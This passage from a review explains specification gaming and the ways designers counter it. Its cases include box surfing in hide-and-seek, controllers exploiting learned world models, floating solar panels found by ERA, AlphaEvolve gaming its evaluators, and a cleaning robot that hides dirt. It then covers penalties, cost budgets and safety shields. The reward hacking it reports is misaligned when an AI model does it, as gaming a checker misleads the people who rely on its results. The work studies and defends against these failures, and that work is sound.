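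Box surfing took much longer to appear. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders were building shelters from boxes. The seekers took another 75 million to learn to climb in using ramps, and within 10 million more the hiders were dragging the ramps to the edge of the arena and locking them there. Baker and colleagues believed this would be the last new strategy. But after 380 million episodes in total (about 91 billion time steps), the seekers began taking a box to a locked ramp, climbing onto the box and riding it to the shelter.

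Seekers could surf on boxes because the movement action applied a force to the agent whether or not it was touching the ground. An agent that held on to the box beneath it therefore carried the box along. This flaw had been in the simulator from the first episode, but seekers had little use for it while they could still move the ramps. A long period of training without exploits is weak evidence that a simulator is sound, since a change elsewhere can make an old flaw worth using. Baker and colleagues did not have to repair the flaw to end the surfing, because the hiders learned to lock all the boxes before building their shelter.

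In a variant of the game, hiders had to protect food from seekers, and the researchers expected them to build a large fort around it. Instead, the hiders used the preparation phase to push the immobile seekers into a corner and wall them in with boxes. They could do this without breaking any physical law because the rules only stopped the seekers from moving themselves and didn't prevent the hiders from moving them.

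### Learned simulators

A growing number of simulators are learned world models, which are neural networks that predict the next state of an environment from its current state and an action. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) draws on more than 400 works, from robotics to agents that browse the web. A learned world model has errors wherever its training data were thin or wrong, and those errors aren't written as rules that a programmer could inspect.

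Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, trained an agent for a scenario in the video game Doom in which monsters shoot fireballs across a room and the score is the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100. They recorded 10,000 episodes of random play and trained one network to compress each frame into 64 numbers. A second network learned to predict the next compressed frame and whether the player would die. They used an evolutionary algorithm to train a small controller entirely inside this learned game. In early experiments, the controller found tricks that don't work in the real game. It moved in ways that kept the simulated monsters from shooting at all in some episodes, and when a fireball did begin to form, it could move so that the fireball vanished.

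The controller's inputs made this easier to find. The predicting network carries a hidden state from step to step, a list of numbers that summarises what has happened so far and helps to determine what the network predicts next. The controller received that list along with the compressed frame, so it could respond to the numbers and learn which movements steered them towards a future without a fireball. Ha and Schmidhuber compare this to giving a player, who would normally see only the screen, access to the game engine's internal memory.

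Their remedy was to make the learned game less predictable. A parameter called temperature sets how much randomness goes into each prediction, and they trained a controller at each of five settings:

| Temperature | Average score in the learned game | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

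A random policy scored 210 in the real game, so the controllers with almost perfect simulated scores did no better there than random play. At a temperature of 0.10, the simulated monsters never shot fireballs, whatever the agent did, so that result shows a broken simulator more than a clever exploit. Higher temperatures made the monsters shoot again and made tricks that depended on exact predictions less reliable, but too much randomness made the game hard to learn.

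More accurate models might seem to be the answer, but *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that accuracy alone will be enough. It adapts the definition of hackability from Skalse and colleagues, replacing the two reward functions with two transition models, T and T′, which state how actions lead from one state to the next. The pair is exploitable if there are two policies such that

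J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π).

If T is reality and T′ the simulator, a reversal means that, of two policies, the one with the higher return in the simulator has the lower return in reality. The paper proves that reversals are essentially unavoidable on large sets of policies, unless the ranking of policies is the same in both models or every policy has the same return in one of them. The earlier proof does not carry over directly, because a return is linear in the rewards but not in the transition probabilities. The new proof instead uses the slopes of the two returns, showing that a reversal exists if a small change of policy raises one return and lowers the other.

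For rewards, restricting the agent to a finite set of policies could avoid the problem, but the paper finds no comparable guarantee for simulators. It also corrects that earlier result, which fails when the visit counts of all the policies lie on a single line. With only two policies, for example, two reward functions that each prefer one policy to the other either agree on which is better, and are equivalent, or disagree, and are hackable. A more hopeful result allows small losses and derives a planning horizon within which no larger reversal can occur.

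These proofs show that harmful reversals exist, but they don't show that an optimiser will run into them. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) measured how often one does. In its Wall task, an agent has to get from one room to another through a door. A planner samples 300 sequences of actions, uses a learned world model to predict where each would lead, keeps the 30 predicted to end closest to the goal, and samples the next 300 from near those. The researchers executed the planner's current plan in the actual simulator after every round. Success rose to 56 per cent of 148 problems after 11 rounds, then fell to 39 per cent after 30 and 28 per cent after 60. The world model predicted throughout that the plans were getting closer to the goal.

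After 30 rounds, the planner's final plans failed on 52 per cent of the problems that one of its earlier plans had solved. Tian and colleagues tested thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner. In seven of them, the final plan failed on between 14 and 68 per cent of the problems already solved, while in the other six the figure was at most 8 per cent. The researchers executed each plan without replanning, and a robot that replans every few steps can correct some of its errors. On Wall, they traced the bad plans to position labels in the training data that disagreed with the images.

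### Physical hardware

Moving the search out of simulation does not remove the error term, because the designers still have to measure a score. Dharna and colleagues retell an experiment that Bird and Layzell published in 2002, in which an evolutionary algorithm configured a real circuit board by setting its switches. The goal was an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady wave, with a frequency of 25,000 cycles per second. Bird and Layzell left out capacitors, which normally set the frequency, to force an unusual solution. The score rewarded a circuit for producing any measurable output, for coming close to the target frequency and for being steady.

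One circuit earned a nearly perfect score, but an oscilloscope showed its frequency fluctuating rapidly. The circuit was amplifying radio signals from nearby computers instead of oscillating. The evolved design connected the board's metal tracks to an open switch, and the tracks acted as an antenna. The scoring procedure sampled the output for only two milliseconds (50 cycles at the target frequency), and some of the signals were steady enough for that long.

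Simulating the circuit would probably have prevented this exploit, since few programmers would think to model the radio waves in the laboratory. Real hardware has no bugs in its physics, but the optimiser can use anything in the room that affects the circuit. A longer sampling period would have exposed this circuit, though perhaps not one that picked up a steadier signal.

### What reaches the checker

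A checker's performance on random runs can be a poor guide to its performance in use, because an optimiser selects runs for high scores, and therefore partly for errors in those scores. The optimiser also selects for the checker's own errors, because it looks for the highest score among the runs that pass, and a larger search is more likely to find an exploit that the checker wrongly accepts. A checker that catches 99 per cent of the exploits in a random sample may be useless if the best-scoring exploit is among the 1 per cent it misses.

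In their planning experiments, Tian and colleagues noticed that some bad plans used actions outside the range of the training data, so they forced every action back into that range. On Wall, this cut the share of solved problems that the planner later lost from 52 to 37 per cent. On a task where a robot arm moves a cube, the share stayed at 16 per cent, because the bad plans there combined permitted actions into sequences that the world model mispredicted.

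They also tried to recognise bad plans from the world model's own predictions. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, the predicted distance to the goal scored 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on the cube task. Measures of how unusual the predicted states looked did little better, scoring at most 0.63. The planner had already selected plans whose predicted futures looked right, so the predictions for good and bad plans looked much the same.

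Testing whether a plan's actions matched its predicted states worked better. Tian and colleagues trained a small network to infer the sum of the actions that should lie between two successive predicted states, and penalised plans whose actions did not match. With this penalty, success on Wall after 30 rounds rose from 39 to 76 per cent.

*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) applies the same reasoning to building the simulator. It treats training as a contest in which an opponent searches for the policy whose simulated value differs most from its real value, and the simulator has to reduce that difference. The designers of the overlap checker could use the same idea by training a robot with the checker on and then watching the highest-scoring runs the checker accepts.

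## Checking results by penalty, cost budget or rejection

When designers discover an exploit, they usually add a rule to the program that scores the results. Brenner and colleagues did this repeatedly in their search for better solar-panel structures, published in May 2026. At the latitude of Boston, a flat panel misses much of the day's light. At seven on a midsummer morning, the sun is only about 20 degrees above the horizon, and a horizontal panel collects barely a third of the light that a panel facing the sun would. Bernardi and colleagues showed in 2012 that three-dimensional structures can collect several times more energy from the same area of roof. One of their designs was an open cube with solar cells on its floor and four walls.

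### Floating panels

Brenner and colleagues gave the 2012 paper to Antigravity, a coding agent from Google. Antigravity found the original simulator's code, reproduced the results and identified several small errors in the optics, which the researchers corrected. A second system, ERA, then searched for better shapes. ERA's language model proposes changes to a program that generates a design, and a tree search selects which versions to develop further. Each program outputs the panels as a list of triangles.

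The simulator scores a design by the energy the design collects on one day, 21 June 2011. Every six minutes from sunrise to sunset, it computes the sun's direction and traces a ray from the centre of each small cell of each panel towards the sun. If the ray hits another panel, the cell is in shade. Otherwise, the cell absorbs power that depends on the angle of the light, and the simulator follows the reflected light for one bounce.

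This calculation does not include weight. The first searches produced designs about four times as efficient as a flat plate, with unsupported panels near the top of the permitted space. Light passed under them and reached the panels below. The optics may well have been correct, since sunlight would behave this way if panels could float.

Antigravity identified the problem and proposed a connectivity test based on breadth-first search, a standard way of exploring a network outwards from a starting point. The test works like this:

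1. Scale and round the coordinates of every corner to whole numbers, so that corners in the same place match despite tiny numerical differences.
2. Put every triangle that touches the ground into a queue.
3. Take a triangle from the queue, and add to the queue any triangle that shares a corner with it and has not been there before.
4. When the queue is empty, compare the number of triangles reached with the total.

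If the search reaches 18 triangles out of 20, two are floating, and the scoring program imposes a heavy penalty.

This test checks whether parts connect at a corner, not whether they are supported, so it passes a heavy roof that touches a wall at one corner, although the roof would fall down. It also fails a panel that rests securely on the middle of another panel's edge, because the two share no corner.

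### Slivers and stacks

Once the scoring program penalised floating panels, ERA found other ways to score highly. Its designs contained slivers less than a millimetre across and stacks of overlapping panels, which intercepted the same light several times without shading one another. Brenner and colleagues trace this to the ray tracer's numerical test for intersections, which missed solid panels across very small gaps. (Many ray tracers ignore hits very close to a ray's starting point, because rounding errors would otherwise make a surface shade itself. That may have been the cause here, but the paper doesn't say.) Some designs also avoided shadows by having panels outside the permitted space.

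The researchers turned their response into a loop. They ran the search, examined the best designs for violations of physics, patched the simulator or the scoring function, and ran the search again. Antigravity inspected the designs together with a human expert, and it also wrote the patches. After these repairs, the search produced the following designs, shown with the two older ones for comparison:

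| Design | Panel area, as a multiple of the base | Daily energy (mWh) | Energy relative to the flat panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat panel | 1 | 1,012.3 | 1.00 |
| High table (two walls and a roof) | at most 3 | 2,011.8 | 1.99 |
| Open cube from 2012 | 5 | 2,265.3 | 2.24 |
| South-facing cavity with a central fin | at most 5 | 2,330.5 | 2.30 |
| Tilted waffle | at most 20 | 2,314.1 | 2.29 |

At equal area, the best new design collected 2.9 per cent more energy than the open cube. The high table is arguably more useful, since it collects 89 per cent of the cube's energy with 40 per cent less panel area. Both gains are small compared with the fourfold score of the floating panels.

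The paper describes the connectivity test in some detail, but for the repair for slivers and stacks it mentions only "overlap penalties", without a formula, a threshold or scores from before and after the change. The scale of the structures is unclear. The paper places them in a space 20 metres wide but reports a peak output of 122.7 milliwatts, when a flat panel of that size would produce tens of kilowatts at noon. It puts the waffle's partitions only 1.75 millimetres apart, which suggests a model a few centimetres wide. A blind spot of just under a millimetre would be negligible in a 20-metre structure, but not in one that small.

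The paper also doesn't show that no exploits remain, for example by scoring the final designs with a different ray tracer. The cavity was the best result of a 200-step search on this simulator, while the open cube predates the search, so some of the cavity's 2.9 per cent lead could be simulator error that the search selected for. Inspection is also less likely to catch exploits this small, because a design that scores four times as much as a flat plate would look suspicious, but one that gains 2 per cent from a shadow the simulator missed would look like a modest improvement.

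### The same loop in mathematics

Tang (2026), in *New certified lower bounds for the moving sofa problem*, describes the repairs to a similar evaluator in more detail. The problem is to find the largest rigid body that can pass through a corridor with a square cross-section and two right-angled turns. The evaluator takes a proposed motion, fills a block with grid points, deletes every point that leaves the corridor during the motion, and calculates the volume from the remaining points.

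Tang optimised the motion against a faster approximation of this score and found three ways the score rose without the body improving. The approximation held part of its interpolation fixed while the path changed, so Tang recomputed that part at intervals. The optimiser also stretched the spacing between the path's control points, which Tang countered with a penalty. It also exploited the coarseness of the grid, and one remedy was to score the best candidates again on a grid twice as fine. Rescoring also shows how much of a gain is real. Tang's first optimised path beat a hand-built one by 0.0031 units of volume on the coarser of two grids but by only 0.0027 on the finer one, so about an eighth of the gain came from the grid.

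The sofa evaluator had no connectivity test either, so it would have counted a body in two separate pieces. Tang rebuilt the bodies for all five paths on coarser grids, and each was in one piece. The search had not exploited this gap, but a later search might.

The moving-sofa evaluator comes from work with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model evolves programs to raise a score. Its users often go through a similar loop. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), they tend to start with a clear objective but underspecified constraints, and the evolved programs sometimes exploit the evaluator, getting a high score by returning a value of an unexpected type. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), which applies AlphaEvolve to a problem in algebraic geometry, warns that an apparently perfect score can come from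 a weak test suite or a defect in the scoring. In all these cases, the loop can remove only those exploits that a person or program recognises as exploits.

### Three ways to enforce a constraint

Even if a checker detects every violation, the designers still have to decide how a violation affects the score. Suppose a valid design scores 100 and each floating panel adds 30 points, so an exploit with ten floating panels scores 400.

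If the designers subtract 200 points from any design with floating panels, the exploit still scores 200 and wins. The penalty has to exceed the exploit's advantage of 300, and designers seldom know that advantage before they see the exploit. Brenner and colleagues say they penalised floating panels "strongly", but don't give the amount. If the fourfold figure refers to daily energy, the penalty had to be at least 1.7 times a flat panel's daily energy for the floating designs to score below the cavity.

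However, a penalty can guide the search if it grows with the size of the violation. At 40 points per floating panel, the exploit scores zero, and each panel the search removes or anchors raises the score by 10. At 20 points per panel, the exploit scores 200 again, and adding more floating panels raises the score.

Designers can instead set a budget for violations. A constrained Markov decision process is a reinforcement learning problem with two running totals, a reward r to maximise and a cost c to keep within a limit d:

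maximise J_R(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ rₜ ]  subject to  J_C(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ cₜ ] ≤ d

Here E is the average over episodes, and γ discounts later costs as well as later rewards. Algorithms usually handle the limit through the Lagrangian, which combines the two totals into one:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ · (J_C(π) − d),  with λ ≥ 0

The algorithm looks for the policy that maximises L and the multiplier λ that minimises L. It raises λ when the cost is over the limit and lowers λ when the cost is under it.

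Suppose each episode in the invented example produces one design, with a cost of 1 if the design is the exploit and 0 otherwise, and the limit on average cost is 0.05. A policy that uses the exploit in a share p of episodes has an average reward of 100 + 300p and an average cost of p. The best permitted policy uses its whole budget, producing the exploit in 5 per cent of episodes and the honest design in the other 95 per cent, for an average reward of 115. If the exploit is actually worth nothing, the true average falls from 100 to 95 while the measured average rises from 100 to 115.

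The Lagrangian also shows how a budget differs from a fixed penalty. With these numbers it becomes

L = 100 + 0.05λ + (300 − λ) · p

If λ is fixed at 200, L is highest when p is 1, so the policy always uses the exploit. If λ is above 300, the policy never uses it. At exactly 300, L is the same for every p, and an algorithm that keeps adjusting λ around this value can hold violations near 5 per cent.

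Budgets of this kind suit quantities such as energy use or wear, where a small amount is acceptable on average, but they make little sense for exploits unless the limit is zero. They also work poorly for a search that delivers a single design. If the search is allowed to break the rule in 5 per cent of its trials and keeps the highest-scoring design, it will return the exploit.

Rejection gives every violating design the worst possible score, or discards it. The exploit loses whether its raw score is 400 or 400,000, so the designers needn't estimate its advantage. But a design with one floating panel gets the same score as a design with ten, so the search can't favour the one that is closer to being valid. If only one random design in 10,000 is valid, the search gets no guidance from the scores until it finds a valid one. This matters less if the search starts from a valid design, as ERA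 did with the structures from 2012.

In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems. One was to arrange cylinders so that they all touch one another. A score that varied continuously with the distances between cylinders made the search faster and more successful than counting the touching cylinders and giving illegal arrangements a score of minus infinity.

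In another problem, the researchers combined rejection with a penalty. The task was to place as few rectangular tiles as possible on a square grid so that every row and every column has exactly one uncovered square. Overlapping tiles brought an infinite penalty. A row or column with the wrong number of uncovered squares added one penalty point for each square too many or too few. Removing a single-square tile from a valid arrangement saves one tile but adds two points, one for the row and one for the column, so the total score gets worse. The search could therefore move through nearly valid arrangements without being rewarded for them. It found the optimal number of tiles for every grid whose side is a perfect square, the only sizes on which the researchers scored it.

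None of these methods can act on a violation the checker misses. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve exploited verifiers that checked a condition such as positivity only at separate points, much as the box passed through the partition between two logged positions.

### A penalty for hiding dirt

Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, tested a fixed penalty in a world small enough to account for every piece of dirt. The October 2026 experiment uses a 25-cell grid with four dirty cells and one cell with a disposal bin. A robot can move, vacuum up dirt, or cover it with a rug. It carries at most one unit of dirt at a time and has to take it to the bin. The proxy reward is the number of cells that don't look dirty to a cheap sensor, up to 24. The true reward is the number of units delivered to the bin, up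 to four.

Osei trained one agent on the sensor's signal alone, for 500 episodes of 40 steps. In its final run it covered two patches of dirt, delivered nothing and reached a sensor reading of 23. For a second agent, Osei defined a cost of 1 each time the robot covers dirt and another 1 if it still holds dirt when the episode ends. Its training reward was the change in the sensor reading minus twice the cost. Both agents also received a small bonus for moving towards the next target, of a form known not to change which policy is best. After 800 episodes, the second agent also reached 23, but it covered nothing and delivered two units.

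As in the invented example, the penalty worked on covering because it was larger than the gain. Covering a patch adds 1 to the sensor reading and costs 2. The cost also has an unusually exact meaning in this world. Every unit of dirt that stops looking dirty has been delivered, covered or left in the robot's hands, so over an episode

gain in sensor reading = units delivered + cost

If the designers capped the cost of each episode at K, the robot would have to deliver at least the sensor gain minus K in every episode, whereas a limit in a constrained Markov decision process usually holds only on average. To enforce the cap, they would have to end the episode or block further violations. Osei proves this bound but doesn't test it, because the experiment used only the fixed penalty.

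The results are also less clean than Osei's summary of them. Osei writes that the second agent neither covered nor abandoned any dirt, but reports a cost of 1 in its final run. Since the agent covered nothing, it must have ended the run still holding a unit it hadn't delivered. Discounting may explain this. Picking up dirt raises the sensor reading immediately, while the penalty for failing to deliver it comes only at the end. With Osei's γ of 0.95, a penalty of 2 that comes at least 14 steps later weighs less than an immediate gain of 1. The first agent's figures don't quite agree either, because its sensor starts at 20 and ends at 23, a gain of 3, but Osei's tally gives 2.

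Besides adding the penalty, Osei recorded 20 episodes of dirt being delivered to the bin and drew half of every training batch from them, because random exploration seldom leads a robot to pick up dirt, find the bin and unload. The penalty removed the incentive to hide dirt but didn't show the robot what to do instead. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote the demonstrations, and the true reward fell back towards that of the first agent.

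Osei tested a single layout and reports one final run for each agent. More importantly, Osei built the two loopholes into the world and wrote the cost to match them. The experiment therefore shows that a penalty can remove a known exploit, but provides no evidence about unknown ones.

### When a constraint rejects a discovery

The height limit for simulated walking robots, which had excluded the hip-driven gait, was originally meant to help them learn. Dharna and colleagues explain that a robot may walk well for ten seconds, then fall and thrash on the ground, losing points for wasted energy. A learning algorithm that judges each step by what follows will then undervalue the good steps too. Ending the trial at the fall avoids this, but it also stops the algorithm from learning any way of moving close to the ground.

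Batra and colleagues, who removed the limit, described each gait by the share of time each foot spent on the ground, and searched for gaits across the whole range. They had assumed that a value of zero for both feet was impossible, but the hip-driven gait came close to it. An earlier evolutionary search produced a similar result with a six-legged robot, which flipped onto its back and moved without its feet touching the ground.

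Whether such a gait is a flaw or a discovery depends partly on whether it would work outside the simulator. Gliding on the hips relies on friction, which a simulator may model badly, so testing the gait on a physical robot would be more informative than debating the height limit further. The floating panels don't need a physical test because nothing supports them.

A constraint can also rightly rule out a genuine discovery, because a result that works in reality may still be unacceptable. Dharna and colleagues describe a reinforcement learning controller for the magnetic coils of a tokamak, a type of fusion reactor. The controller surprised the physicists by keeping the plasma stable for two seconds in the real machine, but it used coils meant for another purpose. This put heavy mechanical strain on the reactor, and the physicists asked the team not to use the method again. The team removed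 the controller's access to those coils and retrained it, and the new controller also worked.

In a third case from the same collection, a constraint would have been a mistake. In 2014, the physicist Mario Krenn wrote a program that assembled virtual experiments in quantum optics. He allowed it two crystals that each emit pairs of entangled photons, with three possible correlated states per pair. He believed the entanglement could have at most 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions, but the program found an arrangement with ten. Krenn had assumed that each crystal would produce one pair. In the program's arrangement, either the first crystal produced all the photons or the second did, and the superposition of these possibilities gave an additional state. Krenn needed several days of discussion with his supervisor to understand the result, which extended a technique from the early 1990s that he had not known.

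If Krenn had programmed a checker to reject anything above nine dimensions as a simulator error, he would have lost the discovery. He had predicted that nine was the best possible outcome based on how he expected the program to use the crystals. The rule that panels need support, however, holds for any structure, however unusual. A constraint is safer when it is a condition that every real solution must meet than when it reflects what designers expect a good solution to look like.

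Even a sound principle can become too narrow when it is coded. A roof of solar panels on slim posts is ordinary engineering, and it would let light in underneath much as the floating panels did. But the designs in the solar study consist only of triangular panels, so a post would have to be a very thin triangle. The connectivity test penalises a roof without posts, and the overlap penalties may also penalise a roof with such thin triangles. A real structure might therefore be able to collect some of the energy that the floating designs did, but the search had no good way to represent it.

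Numerical safety margins raise a similar problem. In one geometry problem, Georgiev and colleagues searched for sets of points with no three on a line. Because rounding errors make exact alignment hard to test, they gave a score of minus infinity to any set in which three points formed a triangle of very small area. This also excluded valid sets with three points nearly in line. The search matched the best known construction in every case they tried but never beat it, and the results don't show whether the margin made a difference.

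Tang found a false reject caused by a bug in the sofa evaluator, which divides by the angle of rotation when it checks a turning motion. If a step has no rotation, the evaluator divides zero by zero and silently sets the volume of the whole body to 0. Sliding straight down a corridor is legitimate, but a path with such a step scored as if nothing could pass through. Tang avoided the error by adding rotations of less than a twentieth of a degree. A search that keeps only its best scores would drop such a path without flagging it, so designers need to look at a sample of what their checker rejects as well as what it accepts.

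## Shields that block an action before it is taken

A shield has to block an action while a violation can still be avoided, so it needs a model of what each action can lead to. Designers can compute the shield from that model and a rule, and prove that no sequence of permitted actions breaks the rule in the model, whatever the agent has learned.

### From a rule to a shield

Alshiekh and colleagues begin with a rule in linear temporal logic, which extends ordinary logic with operators such as G ("at every step") and X ("at the next step"). For an invented water tank whose level must stay between 1 and 10, the rule is

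G(level ≥ 1) ∧ G(level ≤ 10)

The rule a shield enforces has to be a safety rule, which means that any run that breaks it does so at a definite step, and nothing later can repair the damage. "The tank never overflows" is a safety rule, but "the tank is eventually full" isn't, because however long the tank stays half empty, it might still fill up. A program translates the rule into an automaton, a simple machine that reads a run step by step and enters an error state when the run breaks the rule.

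The designers also supply an abstraction, a coarse description of what the environment may do after each action. In this tank, opening the valve for one step raises the level by 1 or 2, and closing it lowers the level by 0 or 1. The abstraction needs no probabilities or rewards, and it can be small even if the real environment has infinitely many states. But it has to include everything the environment can do.

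The rule and the abstraction together define a game. The system player picks actions, the environment player picks among the outcomes that the abstraction allows, and the system player wins by keeping to the rule for ever. The winning region is the set of states from which the system player can do so whatever the environment player picks. An algorithm can find it by elimination:

1. Start with every state that satisfies the rule.
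2. Remove each state in which every action has at least one outcome outside the remaining set.
3. Repeat step 2 until no more states drop out.

The shield permits an action only if all its possible outcomes lie in the winning region. Opening the valve at level x leads to x + 1 or x + 2, and the higher value must not exceed 10, so the shield permits opening at level 8 or below. Closing the valve leads to x or x − 1, and the lower value must be at least 1, so the shield permits closing at level 2 or above.

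| Level | Open the valve | Close the valve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | permitted | blocked |
| 2 to 8 | permitted | permitted |
| 9 and 10 | blocked | permitted |

Every level has at least one safe action, so step 2 removes nothing and the winning region is all ten levels.

The region is often smaller than the set of states that satisfy the rule. In Alshiekh and colleagues' original 100-litre tank, the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. If the small tank's valve had to keep each setting for three steps, opening it could add 6 before it could close again, so the shield would have to block opening above level 4. A tank at level 9 whose valve has been open for one step has not yet broken a rule, but two more steps will take it to at least 11, so the algorithm removes that state. The same reasoning blocks opening the original tank's valve above 93 litres.

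### What the proof guarantees

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that an agent behind such a shield never breaks the rule and always has at least one permitted action. They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, in some environment that fits the abstraction and everything observed so far, taking that action would leave a violation possible whatever the agent did next.

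These proofs assume that the environment is a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the current state, the action and possibly chance. They also assume that the abstraction covers everything the environment does and that the shield receives correct observations.

Suppose the small tank's valve can actually add 3 in one step. At level 8 the shield permits opening the valve, the level rises to 11, and the tank overflows. The proof is still valid, but it only covers a tank that gains at most 2 per step.

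In the formal game, the overflow counts as a win for the shield. When the environment does something the abstraction excludes, the game moves to what Alshiekh and colleagues call a "paradise state", from which the system player always wins. This makes sense for the proof, because the shield only has to work where the abstraction holds. But every action taken in the paradise state stays in the winning region, so a shield built exactly this way permits every action from then on. If the shield reads the exact level at each step, even a harmless jump from 3 to 6 disables it.

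A more cautious abstraction would fix the shield for this tank. If the abstraction assumes that opening can add up to 3, the shield blocks opening above level 7, and the agent loses some openings that would have been safe. But an abstraction can be too cautious to yield any shield. If it assumes that opening might add 10, opening is never safe. Closing at level 1 might lower the level to 0, so level 1 has no safe action and is ruled out. Closing at level 2 might then lead to level 1, so level 2 is ruled out too, and so on until no level remains.

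### Offering safe actions or correcting a choice

Alshiekh and colleagues call a shield preemptive if it lists the safe actions for the agent to choose from. To the agent, this is like working in an environment without the blocked actions. Learning algorithms that converge in ordinary Markov decision processes also converge with such a shield, provided the agent can observe the shield's state as well as the environment's.

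A post-posed shield replaces an agent's unsafe actions with safe ones. Designers can add it to a trained policy, and the agent needs no information about the shield. If they use the shield during training, they have to decide what reward to assign to a rejected action. If they assign the reward earned by the replacement, the agent has no reason to stop proposing the unsafe action. If they assign a penalty, the agent may learn to avoid the action, but is not guaranteed to. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore keep the shield on after training in both cases. They also let the agent submit a ranked list of actions, from which the shield takes the first safe one.

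They tested shields in two grid worlds, a driving simulation, their water tank and the Atari game *Seaquest*, in which a submarine collects divers and must surface before its oxygen runs out. All the reported synthesis times were two seconds or less. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. In *Seaquest* the shield prevented violations without changing the agent's performance, and in most of the other tests shielded agents learned faster. Results also depended on how refused actions were scored. In a grid world with a moving opponent, only the agent that ranked three actions and was not penalized for refused ones found the best route.

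In the grid worlds, the researchers gave the shield an exact model of the environment. The results show that the method works when its assumptions hold, but not what happens when the model is wrong.

### Rules that tolerate some risk

In many environments, almost every action has a small chance of leading to a violation, so a classical shield may block nearly all of them. A common kind of probabilistic shield compares risks instead. For each action, it computes how likely a violation is if the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards, and it blocks the action if this risk is too far above that of the safest alternative.

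Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that such a shield does not keep the total risk below any set limit, because several small risks can add up. They also prove that no shield can both enforce a limit on the probability of a violation and leave alone every policy that respects that limit.

A small example is enough for the proof. Suppose the limit is an average of one violation in every two runs. In each run, the agent enters a left or right room with equal probability, and each room offers a safe action and a risky one that always ends in a violation. A policy that takes the risky action in only one of the rooms stays within the limit, but a policy that takes it in both exceeds the limit. A shield that permits the risky action in both rooms therefore fails to enforce the limit, while one that blocks it in either room interferes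 with an acceptable policy. The shield observes only one run at a time, so it can't determine what the agent would have done in the other room.

Heck and colleagues decide in advance which risks to permit, for example only the one in the left room. They build a shield from logged choices, adding one at a time and keeping each choice only if the worst policy the shield permits stays within the limit. In a simulated drone delivery with a limit of 20 per cent, an agent trained only for reward had a 24 per cent probability of failure without a shield. A classical shield permitted 21 per cent of the agent's actions and removed the risk. Their shield permitted 66 per cent, and the probability of failure was 20 per cent. In a power-management task with a limit of 5 per cent, a shield that compared risks action by action blocked nothing, and the agent failed 48 per cent of the time.

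These guarantees require designers to know the exact probability of every outcome, which is more than the classical guarantees require. When the violation is an exploit, tolerating risk also has the same drawback as a cost budget, because the agent may use the whole allowance, as the delivery drone did.

### Shields that change during use

Designers of large environments often cannot analyse every state in advance. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) instead computes the shield during play, in a two-player version of the video game Snake. A snake can turn only at crossings. While it moves along a corridor, the shield calculates how likely each turn at the next crossing is to cause a collision within a set number of steps, taking into account every move the opponent might make.

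Looking 17 steps ahead took less than a second even in the slowest of 200 trials. An earlier shield, computed in advance for a similar game on a map of comparable size, needed about six hours to cover 10 steps. But the calculation time grows exponentially with the number of steps and has no guaranteed maximum, so the method suits agents that can wait for the result. A short look-ahead may also lead the agent into a position where every continuation is dangerous, whereas the winning region of a classical shield excludes such positions.

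Heck and colleagues extend a shield while it is in use, but only between episodes. They prove that extending it at every step can allow unsafe policies, even if each version of the shield is safe by itself. In the example with two rooms, a shield extended to permit the risk in whichever room the agent has entered would end up permitting it in both.

*Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) describes shields whose strength an operator can adjust while a trained robot is running. These shields also enforce liveness rules, which require something good to happen eventually, such as a visit to a charging station. A low setting only slightly shifts the policy's action probabilities towards the station, while a high one sends the robot there urgently. The operator can add rules during the run, and the shield can adapt if the robot loses the use of an actuator. The shield requires information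 about which moves are possible, but not about how probable their outcomes are.

### Continuous actions and fallback controllers

A robot's motors accept a continuous range of forces, so a shield cannot check every action separately. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, add a safety layer, a calculation that makes the smallest change to an action that satisfies the constraint. It predicts the next value of a measured quantity c, such as a temperature or a position, with the formula

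c(next) ≈ c + g · a

Here a is the action and g is the quantity's sensitivity to it, which a small neural network estimates from the current state. If the limit is C and the prediction exceeds it, the layer replaces a with

a* = a − g · (c + g · a − C) / (g · g)

Suppose a ball is at 0.85 on a line, the limit is 0.9, g is 0.1 and the policy proposes an action of 1. The predicted position is 0.95, which is 0.05 past the limit. The layer reduces the action by 0.5, so the ball should stop at 0.9. The formula assumes that at most one constraint needs correcting at a time, which is usually true of an object avoiding the nearest wall.

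Dalal and colleagues trained the network on 1,000 episodes of random actions for each of four simulated tasks, in which a ball or a spaceship had to stay within boundaries. With the layer in place, they recorded no violations in any of ten runs per task. When they instead penalised the agent for coming within a set distance of a boundary, there were many violations at every distance they tried. They set the limits a little inside the real boundaries, because a moving object can't stop at once.

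Unlike a shield from a safety game, the layer has no proof of safety, because its model is learned. More accurate predictions did not reliably make it safer, since training on episodes that each repeated a single random action improved the predictions but produced a worse safety layer.

Engineers have long used a related arrangement called Simplex. An advanced but unproven controller runs the system, and a simple, verified fallback controller takes over before the system leaves the region where the fallback can keep it safe. Könighofer and colleagues also describe model predictive shielding, a version that checks before each action whether the fallback could still reach a permanently safe state within a set number of steps. If it couldn't, the fallback takes control. The designers need to verify only the fallback, however complicated the learned controller is. But the fallback imposes its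 own action, whereas a shield built from a game lets the agent choose any safe action.

### When the model may be false

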